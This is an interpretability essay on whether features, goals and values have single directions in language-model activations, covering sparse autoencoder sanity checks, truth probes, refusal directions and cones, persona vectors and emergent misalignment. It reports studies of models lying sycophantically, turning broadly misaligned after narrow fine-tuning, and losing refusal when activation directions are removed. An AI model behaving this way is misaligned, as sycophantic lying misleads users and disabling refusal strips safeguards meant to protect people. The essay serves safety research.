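In experiments with artificial data, the type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They tested four types of autoencoder and counted how many true directions each one recovered:

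| Type of autoencoder | Features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest readings on every input, whereas the other types let the number vary. When some features were rarer, all four types explained about 70% of the variance, so that measure did not show which had found more features. When features were equally common, TopK found their directions, which shows that the data determined them, but the other three types failed to find them. When frequencies varied, the autoencoders recovered mostly the common features, as the recovery principle would suggest.

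Features are harder to recover from more realistic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulated 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including features that tend to occur together and features that depend on others. None of the five types of autoencoder it tested performed perfectly. Matching pursuit, which finds features one at a time, improved the reconstruction without learning the true features. Vompa's better reconstructions with it on real models are therefore weak evidence that it found better features.

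### Scores that barely trained directions can match

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers evaluate dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on Gemma-2-2B by restricting what the autoencoders could learn. In their main baseline, every writing direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the scores they report for full training and for their restricted baselines:

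| Score | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score on these measures therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The argument assumes that the restricted directions are nearly meaningless, which may not be quite right. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that start. The restricted autoencoders may have turned partway towards real features, which would explain some of their success. When the directions could not move at all, the variance explained fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of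 sparse autoencoders in general.

Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds is a stricter test. If two restricted dictionaries start from different random directions and each turns one direction as far as it can towards the same feature, each of those directions would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. The test requires different starting directions. Paulo and Belrose point out that an earlier study found good matches between layers of Gemma 2 using dictionaries that all had the same seed, which probably contributed to the result.

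### Splitting, absorption and features that depend on others

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one in some cases that the broad one should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L may fail to activate on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

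Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose "lion" activates a starts-with-L feature and a lion feature, both with value 1, so h = a_L + a_lion. If the dictionary replaces a_lion with a_L + a_lion, it needs only one active feature for "lion" instead of two, and the starts-with-L feature stays inactive on that word. Tang and colleagues prove that such patterns are possible whenever broad concepts divide into narrower ones. In their example, one feature responds to border collies and another to all other dog breeds.

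The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here, because "lion" never occurs without its first letter and the combinations are not rich. More generally, suppose that a child feature j is active only when its parent i is. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + λz_j) a_i + z_j (a_j − λa_i)

On the right-hand side, the same features are active on the same inputs and no values are negative, but the child has a different direction. We cannot tell from the activation vectors which version is correct. So Peng and colleagues' result for hierarchies guarantees only that, if the family is common enough, a large enough dictionary will have features for both parents and children that are active on approximately the right inputs.

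It also implies that a parent feature lost to splitting should return as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found this for several letters. The table shows how often the Gemini dictionaries' feature for the prefix "a" responded to inputs with four longer prefixes:

| Directions in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
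| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included part of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the parent and its children had separate features.

The parent feature's return may depend less on dictionary size than it appears to in the table. The largest dictionary allowed 128 active features per text, and the other two allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the parent feature no longer disappeared. Splitting here seems to come mainly from setting the limit on active features too low, which favors merged directions.

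Even with a generous limit, the angle between a parent and its child can remain undetermined after we choose an inner product. Suppose a_i and a_j are orthogonal and have length 1. Replacing a_j with a_j − λa_i gives the child a cosine of −λ/√(1 + λ²) with its parent, which is 0 when λ = 0 and −0.71 when λ = 1. If the parent's value is always at least as large as the child's, λ can also be −1, which gives the merged direction, with a cosine of 0.71. All three versions produce exactly the same activation vectors.

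## What would it take for a goal or value to have one direction?

The statement that a goal has a single well-defined direction combines four claims, and superposition casts doubt on only some of them. Let z_g be the goal's strength on a given input, such as how hard a model is trying to please the user, and let a_g be the goal's writing direction.

| Claim | In symbols | Does superposition threaten it? |
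|---|---|---|
| Some vector carries the goal's strength | h contains the term z_g a_g | No |
| The vector is unique up to scale | No vector in another direction does the same job | Not by itself |
| A linear reading of the goal picks up nothing else | Some b has b · a_g = 1 and b · a_j = 0 for every other feature j | Yes |
| Changing the goal changes nothing else | Some v has b_g · v = 1 and b_j · v = 0 for every other feature j | Yes |

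The first claim holds under superposition because features still have writing directions. The second depends mainly on sparsity and on how freely features combine, as the uniqueness theorem showed. The last two are about interference.

Evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the claim that a feature is statistically present in h to the claim that it explains the network's computation. A steering experiment reaches their fifth level if it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, even if it also changes other features.

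Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, come closer to the last two claims. They look for a subspace that holds all the information about a concept and nothing else, and that can be removed without damaging other information. They remove it by orthogonal projection, so their criteria depend on the inner product.

Guerner and colleagues also show how correlations can mislead such a test. Suppose a model uses "go" only in the singular, 70% of the time, and "walk" only in the plural, 30% of the time. The verb then reveals the number, so removing the true number direction still leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number. Guerner and colleagues avoid this by measuring information as if the two parts of h varied independently. The same problem can arise when testing for a goal. If a model tries to please only users who are upset, a probe for the goal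 may be detecting the user's mood, so we need inputs where one is present without the other.

### When a goal can be read in isolation

There is a reading direction that responds to the goal and ignores every other feature if and only if the goal's writing direction, a_g, is not a linear combination of the other features' writing directions.

Suppose first that a_g is a linear combination, the sum of c_j a_j over the other features. If b has a dot product of zero with every a_j, then

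b · a_g = sum of c_j (b · a_j) = 0

Any reading that ignores all the other features therefore ignores the goal too.

If a_g lies outside the span, we can write it as a_g = s + p, where s is its orthogonal projection onto the span and p is perpendicular to the span. The vector p is not zero, because otherwise a_g would be in the span. Its dot product with every other writing direction is zero, and p · a_g = p · s + p · p = |p|². So b = p/|p|² gives the reading we want.

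The proof uses the dot product to find b, but the condition depends only on which directions are linear combinations of others. As noted earlier, the same condition determines whether some M can make the goal orthogonal to everything else.

For example, three features in a three-dimensional space might have the writing directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), while the goal has (1, 1, 1). The goal's cosine with the third feature is 0.82, yet the reading direction b = (0, 0, 1) reads the goal perfectly. If we add a feature with the direction (0, 1, 1), the goal's direction becomes the sum of that feature's and the first one's, and no linear reading can isolate the goal. Still, if the new feature is active on only one input in a million, b will be wrong only on those inputs.

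### How many goals can be isolated?

When n is greater than d, at most d − 1 features can satisfy the condition. Suppose m features do, and let R be the span of the other features' directions. The m directions are linearly independent and their span meets R only at zero, because otherwise one of them would be a combination of other features' directions. So m plus the dimension of R is at most d. Since m ≤ d < n, at least one feature is left over. Its direction is nonzero, so R has dimension at least 1 and m is at most d − 1. A layer reaches this limit when d − 1 features each have their own axis and all the others share the last one.

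The impossibility result therefore does not prevent any particular goal from having an isolated direction. Isolating a few goals also adds little interference among the other features. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the sum of a feature's squared interference with the others must average at least about 243. Giving 100 goals a dimension each raises that minimum to about 249 for the remaining features.

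But if the directions are random, any d of the other features almost certainly span the whole layer, so no feature is isolated. To isolate a goal, something in training would have to keep all the other features within d − 1 dimensions. Partial isolation is easier to achieve, and a goal with a leverage of 0.9, or about nine-tenths of a dimension, has a minimum squared interference of only 0.11.

The fourth claim has a matching condition. We can change the goal alone exactly when b_g lies outside the span of the other reading directions. The proof is the same, with the reading and writing directions swapped. If the network reads every feature with as little interference as possible, the same features meet both conditions, because one invertible matrix turns every writing direction into the matching reading direction, apart from its length.

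Otherwise, a goal may meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the goal has the writing direction (1, 0) and two other features have (0, 1) and (0, −1). We can read the goal perfectly with (1, 0). But if later layers read the other two features with (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), each reading is correct for its own feature and also responds to the goal at half strength. Adding any nonzero vector then changes at least one of these two readings, so we cannot change the goal alone.

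### Would an important goal get its own dimension?

In toy models, the most important features often get dimensions of their own. A goal that affects much of what a model does seems important, so perhaps training gives it its own dimension.

A small extension of the earlier two-feature calculation supports this. Suppose a goal has importance G and is active with probability q. It competes for one dimension with a feature that has importance 1 and is active with probability p. Representing only the goal costs p. Representing both in opposite directions costs (1 + G)pq. Giving the goal the whole dimension is therefore better than sharing when

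q > 1/(1 + G)

A goal ten times as important as the other feature must be active on more than about 9% of inputs. Gq must also exceed p for the goal to be worth keeping.

Applying this to a language model's goals extrapolates from toy models, and I would not rely on it much. "Importance" in these models means weight in the training loss. A goal that matters a lot for safety may hardly affect the loss, especially if the model rarely acts on it.

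A goal that is nearly always active may not need a direction either. The calculation assumes that the network predicts zero for a dropped feature, but Shi and colleagues point out that predicting the feature's average gives a smaller error. Dropping the goal then adds only Gq(1 − q) to the loss. If G = 10 and the goal is active on 99.9% of inputs, that is about 0.01, compared with about 0.02 for dropping an ordinary feature that is active on 2% of inputs. The network can build a constant goal into its weights and use the dimension for something else.

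Important features can also interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, using a network without biases. When both features are important and often active, they can end up with the same weight, about 0.71, even if they are uncorrelated. The network's output for each feature is then half the sum of the two values, so the outputs don't show which feature is active. If two goals shared a dimension in this way, we would find one direction that responded to both.

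The argument is strongest for a goal that switches on and off often and has a large effect on the training loss. We could test it by measuring the leverage of the goal's direction in a large dictionary. If the dictionary omitted some features, the result would be an upper estimate, because adding directions can only lower the leverage of the existing ones.

### Goals that are not single features

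A goal may be a compound of features rather than the single feature we have assumed so far. Suppose trying to please the user consists of agreeing and giving praise, so that a_g = a_agree + a_praise. Any linear reading that gives zero for both parts also gives zero for the goal, however many spare dimensions the layer has. This is not a real problem, since we can ask for a reading that gives zero for everything except the parts.

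It is harder to defend the claim that the goal has only one direction. If the goal's strength is the average of the two values, we can add 1 to it by raising agreement by 2, praise by 2, or both by 1, and each of these changes has a different direction. If the goal is present only when both parts are, its strength is not a linear function of their values, although a threshold could still detect it.

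A goal also has a structure that a sum of concepts can lose. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" both involve the concepts of killing and humans. We also need to know whether the model represents an outcome as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

For example, suppose a chess program wants to win and believes it is losing, and its activation vector is

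a_goal + a_win + a_belief + a_lose

A program that wants to lose and believes it is winning would have the same vector. A network could avoid this by using a separate direction for every combination of attitude and outcome, but three attitudes and 10,000 outcomes would require 30,000 directions. Alternatively, it could mark which concepts belong together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who studied how models link a name to a country and found that linked concepts have matching values in a separate "binding subspace". If goals work like this, wanting to win is a match between two vectors rather than either vector alone.

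The representation of a goal can also change while the model works. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and its planned moves. As the agent reasoned, the information in its activations shifted from broader spatial information and longer plans towards the next action. A direction fitted before reasoning may not work afterwards, or vice versa.

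A goal also doesn't have to be in one layer. In the coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, the 122 attention heads that carried the next sub-goal were spread over layers 28 to 55 of 64. The sum of these heads' outputs could be turned into a description of the next step, but the residual stream from the same part of the network could not. A search for one direction in one layer could therefore miss the sub-goal.

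Their results also complicate the claim about changing a goal. When they prevented the 122 heads from attending to the task and the code, the model could still usually carry out the next step, and its performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads. Other heads can apparently supply the same information, so editing one copy of a goal may have little effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the task description and the code it has written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token.

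### Goals that are only dispositions

Some goals may have no feature of their own. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which would be in a network's activations, from standing attitudes, which would be in its weights. He also questions what researchers have found when a feature is active during sycophantic answers. Sycophancy looks more like a character trait than a concept, and a model can be sycophantic without representing "I will be sycophantic" as a goal.

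A goal could be stored in a network's weights without having a direction in its activations. Suppose a thermostat's heating output is ReLU(70 − x), where x is the measured temperature. Its only activation is x. The target of 70 degrees is a constant in the weights, so no probe on the activations can find it.

We can still steer the thermostat. If we subtract 5 from x, the output becomes

ReLU(70 − (x − 5)) = ReLU(75 − x)

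The thermostat now behaves exactly like one with a target of 75, although we changed only its measurement of the temperature. Steering a language model could mislead us in the same way, because a vector that makes the model act as if it had a new goal may instead have changed the model's representation of the facts.

### A leaky reading and an indefinite goal

If the features and their directions are well defined, the strength of a model's goal has a definite value even when the goal's direction overlaps with others. The overlap causes interference, which also has a definite value and makes our reading of the goal's strength inaccurate. We can improve the reading with a better decoder or by measuring the features that interfere. The uniqueness theorem applies to overlapping directions too, so overlap does not imply that another set of directions would fit equally well.

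Rival dictionaries that do fit equally well raise a more serious problem. They can arise when one goal is active only when another is, as with the parent and child features discussed earlier. Suppose a model tries to please the user only when it is also trying to help, and the writing directions are (1, 0) for helping and (0, 1) for pleasing. The activation vector (1, 1) then means that both have strength 1. If a rival dictionary keeps the direction for helping but uses (−1, 1) for pleasing, the same vector means that helping has strength 2 and pleasing has strength 1. Because both dictionaries fit equally well, the fit cannot determine whether the model is trying to help with strength 1 or 2.

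This example has only two features in two dimensions, and they are orthogonal in the first dictionary. Superposition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of indeterminacy.

Looking at later layers may settle the question. The first dictionary reads helping with (1, 0), and the second reads it with (1, 1). If every later computation that depends on helping uses (1, 0), we have good reason to prefer the first dictionary. If some use (1, 0) and others use (1, 1), there may be no single correct answer.

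### Many steering vectors for one effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. For small changes, adding a steering vector v to the activation h changes the model's outputs by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with h. If Jv_0 = 0, then v and v + v_0 have the same effect. Whenever the rank of J is less than d, the dimension of h, infinitely many vectors in different directions have the same effect.

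The algebra is correct, but J depends on the input. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if v_0 has no effect for any input, which is a much stronger requirement than having no effect for one.

The experiments covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This shows that many vectors can produce similar scores, but the added vectors may still have had other effects, because a trait classifier would not detect most side effects.

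In the most striking case, two vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54 but produced similar scores. One of them was a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so the method could equally have returned the opposite vector. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector did much. To check, we would need to compare each vector's score with the score without steering.

Even if many vectors steer equally well, the model may still have one writing direction for the goal. Venkatesh and Kurapath's result limits what we can learn from outputs, but activation vectors provide further evidence and may identify a direction that outputs alone cannot.

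### Do goals have to be inside the model?

Whether a goal is definite also depends on what we think a goal is. Chalmers traces the question to the problem of radical interpretation, which is the problem of working out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person, including what happens in the brain.

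The best argument for looking inside a system is that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. A thermostat set to 75 degrees and one set to 70 with a sensor that reads 5 degrees too low will heat a room identically. But if that sensor also feeds a display, and the display is 5 degrees too low, we have good reason to blame the sensor. We can therefore use internal connections to tell a mistaken belief from a different goal when the heating alone is not enough. On this view, a goal can be real even if a probe picks up other features and measures it poorly.

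*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) follows Quine and Davidson in arguing that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain an AI agent equally well, even if we assume that the agent is ideally rational. Given this indeterminacy, a record of the agent's goals would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. According to the abstract, we must either find stricter constraints or give up the idea that interpretation determines what an agent believes and wants. Internal evidence could supply some of those constraints, but the example of helping and pleasing shows that it may not always be enough.

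A third view, interpretationism, is that behaviour fixes what a system wants. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. No particular internal state has to correspond to each belief or desire. This fits how we treat people, since we attribute goals to them without knowing anything about their neurons. It also explains why two networks that compute the same function with different internal directions should count as having the same goals. A goal could then be definite even if none of the four claims in the table were true of it.

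The thermostat is an obvious difficulty because its heating fits two combinations of belief and goal. An interpretationist can reply that its display also counts as behaviour. If two interpretations still fit everything the system would do in every situation, the interpretationist can accept that no further fact decides between them. I think this answer is reasonable for a thermostat, but it is harder to accept for an AI agent that wants to help us under one interpretation and doesn't under the other.

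The evidence on language models does not decisively favour one view. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that these models have robust internal representations, but that it is unclear whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. A clean direction for a goal would be better evidence of the representations than of the dispositions. Even an interpretationist has a use for such a direction, because a model's dispositions include what it would do in untested situations, and its activations may help to predict that.

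## What have experiments on truth, refusal and character directions found?

Many experiments have looked for directions that represent whether a statement is true, whether a model will refuse a request, or whether it will act in an evil or sycophantic way, but few have looked for the direction of a goal. Early studies of truth, refusal and character often reported a single direction for each. Later studies have usually found several, or found that the direction depends on the layer, the task or the training data.

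The usual method is to take the average activation vector for texts with the property, subtract the average for texts without it, and test the resulting direction by classifying new texts or by steering. Many of the classification results below use AUROC, which for truth is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair wrongly.

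### Truth: one direction, then two

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how LLaMA-2 models represent simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced single activation vectors with those from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing vectors at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The vectors at that position formed separate clusters for true and false statements, and steering could make the model treat false statements as true.

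A probe might detect probable text instead of true text, so Marks and Tegmark included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that detected probability would therefore tend to get the negated statements wrong.

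Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between plain and negated statements in some layers. The two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and lined up only after that.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such results with two directions. They approximated each activation vector by

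topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

A difference of averages over plain statements therefore gives a multiple of t_G + t_P, while negated statements give a multiple of t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

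(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, a probe trained on statements without negation labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. We would expect the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw if t_G starts shorter than t_P and becomes longer than t_P in later layers.

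In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in five other models. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" revealed no important third dimension. But after they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though not about other topics. They conclude only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

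They also tested a classifier based on t_G on role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent needs to sell a house with termites. It correctly classified 94% of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. It was trained only on simple factual statements, so it is unlikely to have learned cues specific to these scenarios.

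### The layer, the task and the prompt

The second dimension may be a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. In layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts when t_P is longer.

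Even in layer 25, a probe trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, though it transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and". A probe trained on the counting statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer. A probe trained on a two-city version, which the model can solve without counting, reached only 0.57.

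Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth probe's direction, making it almost orthogonal to the one fitted without the question. This doesn't mean the question damaged the representation, because probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred better to simple facts when the prompt included an instruction to assess correctness. They classified the facts with an AUROC of 0.96 with the instruction, but transferred weakly without it.

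Harder statements in these tests were also longer, so difficulty may not explain all of the failures. Still, the results support Lee and colleagues' argument that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. For example, the phrase "the truth direction of Llama-3.1-8B" specifies the model but not the layer, feature definition or dataset.

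### General and specific truth directions

Plain and negated statements can share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind fails on the other. Suppose the general truth direction t_G is (1, 0) and the polarity-dependent direction t_P is (0, 1). A probe along (1, 1) works for plain statements and fails for negated ones, but a probe along (1, 0) works for both.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same thing on a larger scale in Llama-3.3-70B. They used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others. They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

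- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question on its own. It then changes its answer to match that of a user who claims expertise.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie.

A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on all of them, so a general direction exists. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that training on several datasets improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models. Finding the general direction seems to require varied data, and a probe that uses it might still miss a new kind of lie.

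The choice of inner product made a large difference to these comparisons. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. Ying and colleagues got 98% with

b_1^T Σ b_2 / √((b_1^T Σ b_1)(b_2^T Σ b_2))

where b_1 and b_2 are the probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test texts, so an invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect it. It is not surprising that two probes whose readings agree on a set of texts also classify those texts similarly. But the measure depends on the texts, so two truth probes can be almost parallel on one dataset and far from parallel on another.

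To find out how many truth directions there are, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the data, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked for one type of truth and were near chance on the rest.

These are counts of reading directions, and one writing direction can produce several. Suppose h = z (1, 1) plus noise, where z is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The best probe is close to (1, 0), because the first coordinate is less noisy. If we project it out, a second probe close to (0, 1) still classifies about 97% of statements correctly. We would then count two orthogonal truth directions, even though the model writes truth along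 only one direction. The specific directions are harder to explain this way, because a leftover part of one shared feature should have worked on the other types too.

Steering produced a different ranking. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the odds of a correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. Specific directions raised these odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which this test doesn't measure. Another possible reason is that they steered with the probes' own vectors, which are reading directions. The effects are also small, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a general truth feature.

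Training can change how these directions relate. Probes trained on facts, logic, fiction and definitions detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A direction fitted before chat training might therefore miss the kind of lying that the training encourages.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a model would represent truth in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and, much later, began to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its loss. This account would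 apply to a goal only if representing that goal also helped with prediction or earned a reward in later training.

### Refusal: one direction, then a cone

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Yao and colleagues point out that this work used one vector for two kinds of intervention. The vector's length affected the result of one intervention, while only its direction mattered for the other. Both interventions worked, but they test different claims about the vector.

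In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting average activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affected refusal. A cone here is the set of all sums of a few orthogonal vectors with non-negative coefficients, so a cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions.

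A model with only one refusal feature can still have a cone of effective steering vectors. Suppose later layers detect refusal by reading along the single direction (1, 1). Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any sum of them with positive coefficients raises that reading, so this one feature produces a two-dimensional cone. In five dimensions, at least one of the five orthogonal vectors must have a cosine of 0.45 or less with the reading direction, so its effect would be weaker. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the least effective directions became weaker as they added dimensions.

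Their tests of independence are better evidence for more than one mechanism. They first found a refusal direction orthogonal to the one obtained from averages. Intervening on either direction still changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. For example, if the next layer turns (x, y) into (x, y + x/2), adding 2 to the first coordinate adds 1 to the second, although the two axes are orthogonal. An inner product describes the angles within one layer, so it doesn't capture this effect, which comes from the step to the next layer.

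They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer considered. They found several directions that each affected refusal and approximately met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several together had more effect than intervening on one. This suggests that the model has more than one mechanism for refusal, although they optimised every direction towards the same target responses.

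Intervening on refusal with the direction from averages also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, in all seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues compared. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with that direction and to 51.4 with the optimised one. Across the seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction, so some of the original side effect came from the choice of vector. The rest could come from overlap that no vector avoids, or from a real connection between refusing and answering truthfully.

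### Different reasons for refusing

A model may refuse because a request is harmful, because it lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions were distinct, but those concerning safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest. Steering along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Based on an analysis with sparse autoencoders, the paper attributes this similarity to a shared core of features that produces refusal, while other features shape its style.

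*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variance in activations took more principal components for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. This is weak evidence that the refusals themselves take up more dimensions, because the variance also includes differences in what the requests were about.

*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different positions in the prompt. In the finding most relevant to goals, a model could still represent a request as harmful even when it no longer refused. Behaviour alone would not have revealed this, since a model that did not represent the request as harmful would also have complied.

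### Character and emergent misalignment

The method in *Persona vectors* needs only a written definition of a trait. It compares a model's activations when the model displays the trait with its activations when it does not. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and others covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Steering with the resulting vectors produced the expected behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models tested included Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

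Anthropic presents persona vectors as a way to monitor and control a model's personality during deployment. Their success in small open models does not show that they work as well in Anthropic's own products. Persona vectors are computed by contrasting two sets of responses, unlike the sparse autoencoder features that Anthropic used in assessing Claude Opus 4.6, which come from a learned dictionary.

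Other researchers have looked for a direction behind emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the main result, by Soligo and colleagues in 2025. They computed directions by subtracting average activations in models trained on different datasets. These directions had cosines above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one of them from a model's activations reduced its share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

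Cosines this high cannot be chance. However, Soligo and colleagues warned that the success of one direction does not rule out a representation with several dimensions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds its direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses and notes that it may partly encode the responses' content or style as well as misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement depends on the format of the training data. They rewrote some datasets so that similar content appeared as computer code instead of conversation, and compared the directions from the resulting models:

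| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

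They then tried to reduce misalignment in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%. The two directions were almost orthogonal, so a small cosine between them did not guarantee that removing the second would leave the rate of misalignment unchanged. This was one test on one model, and it does not show what else the second direction represented. Still, it is a clear reason not to use a misalignment direction from one model to correct another without testing it there first.

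Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that these models acquired a general evil persona. After training, a model gave more evil answers to prompts that the base model had represented as similar to the training data. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance from that data and evilness averaged −0.75. Instructing the base models to be evil produced no consistent pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08. Training on insecure code and instructing a model to be evil therefore cause misbehavior in different situations. These results would also fit a persona that is active mainly on prompts similar to its training data, so they are stronger evidence against an always-active persona than against personas in general.

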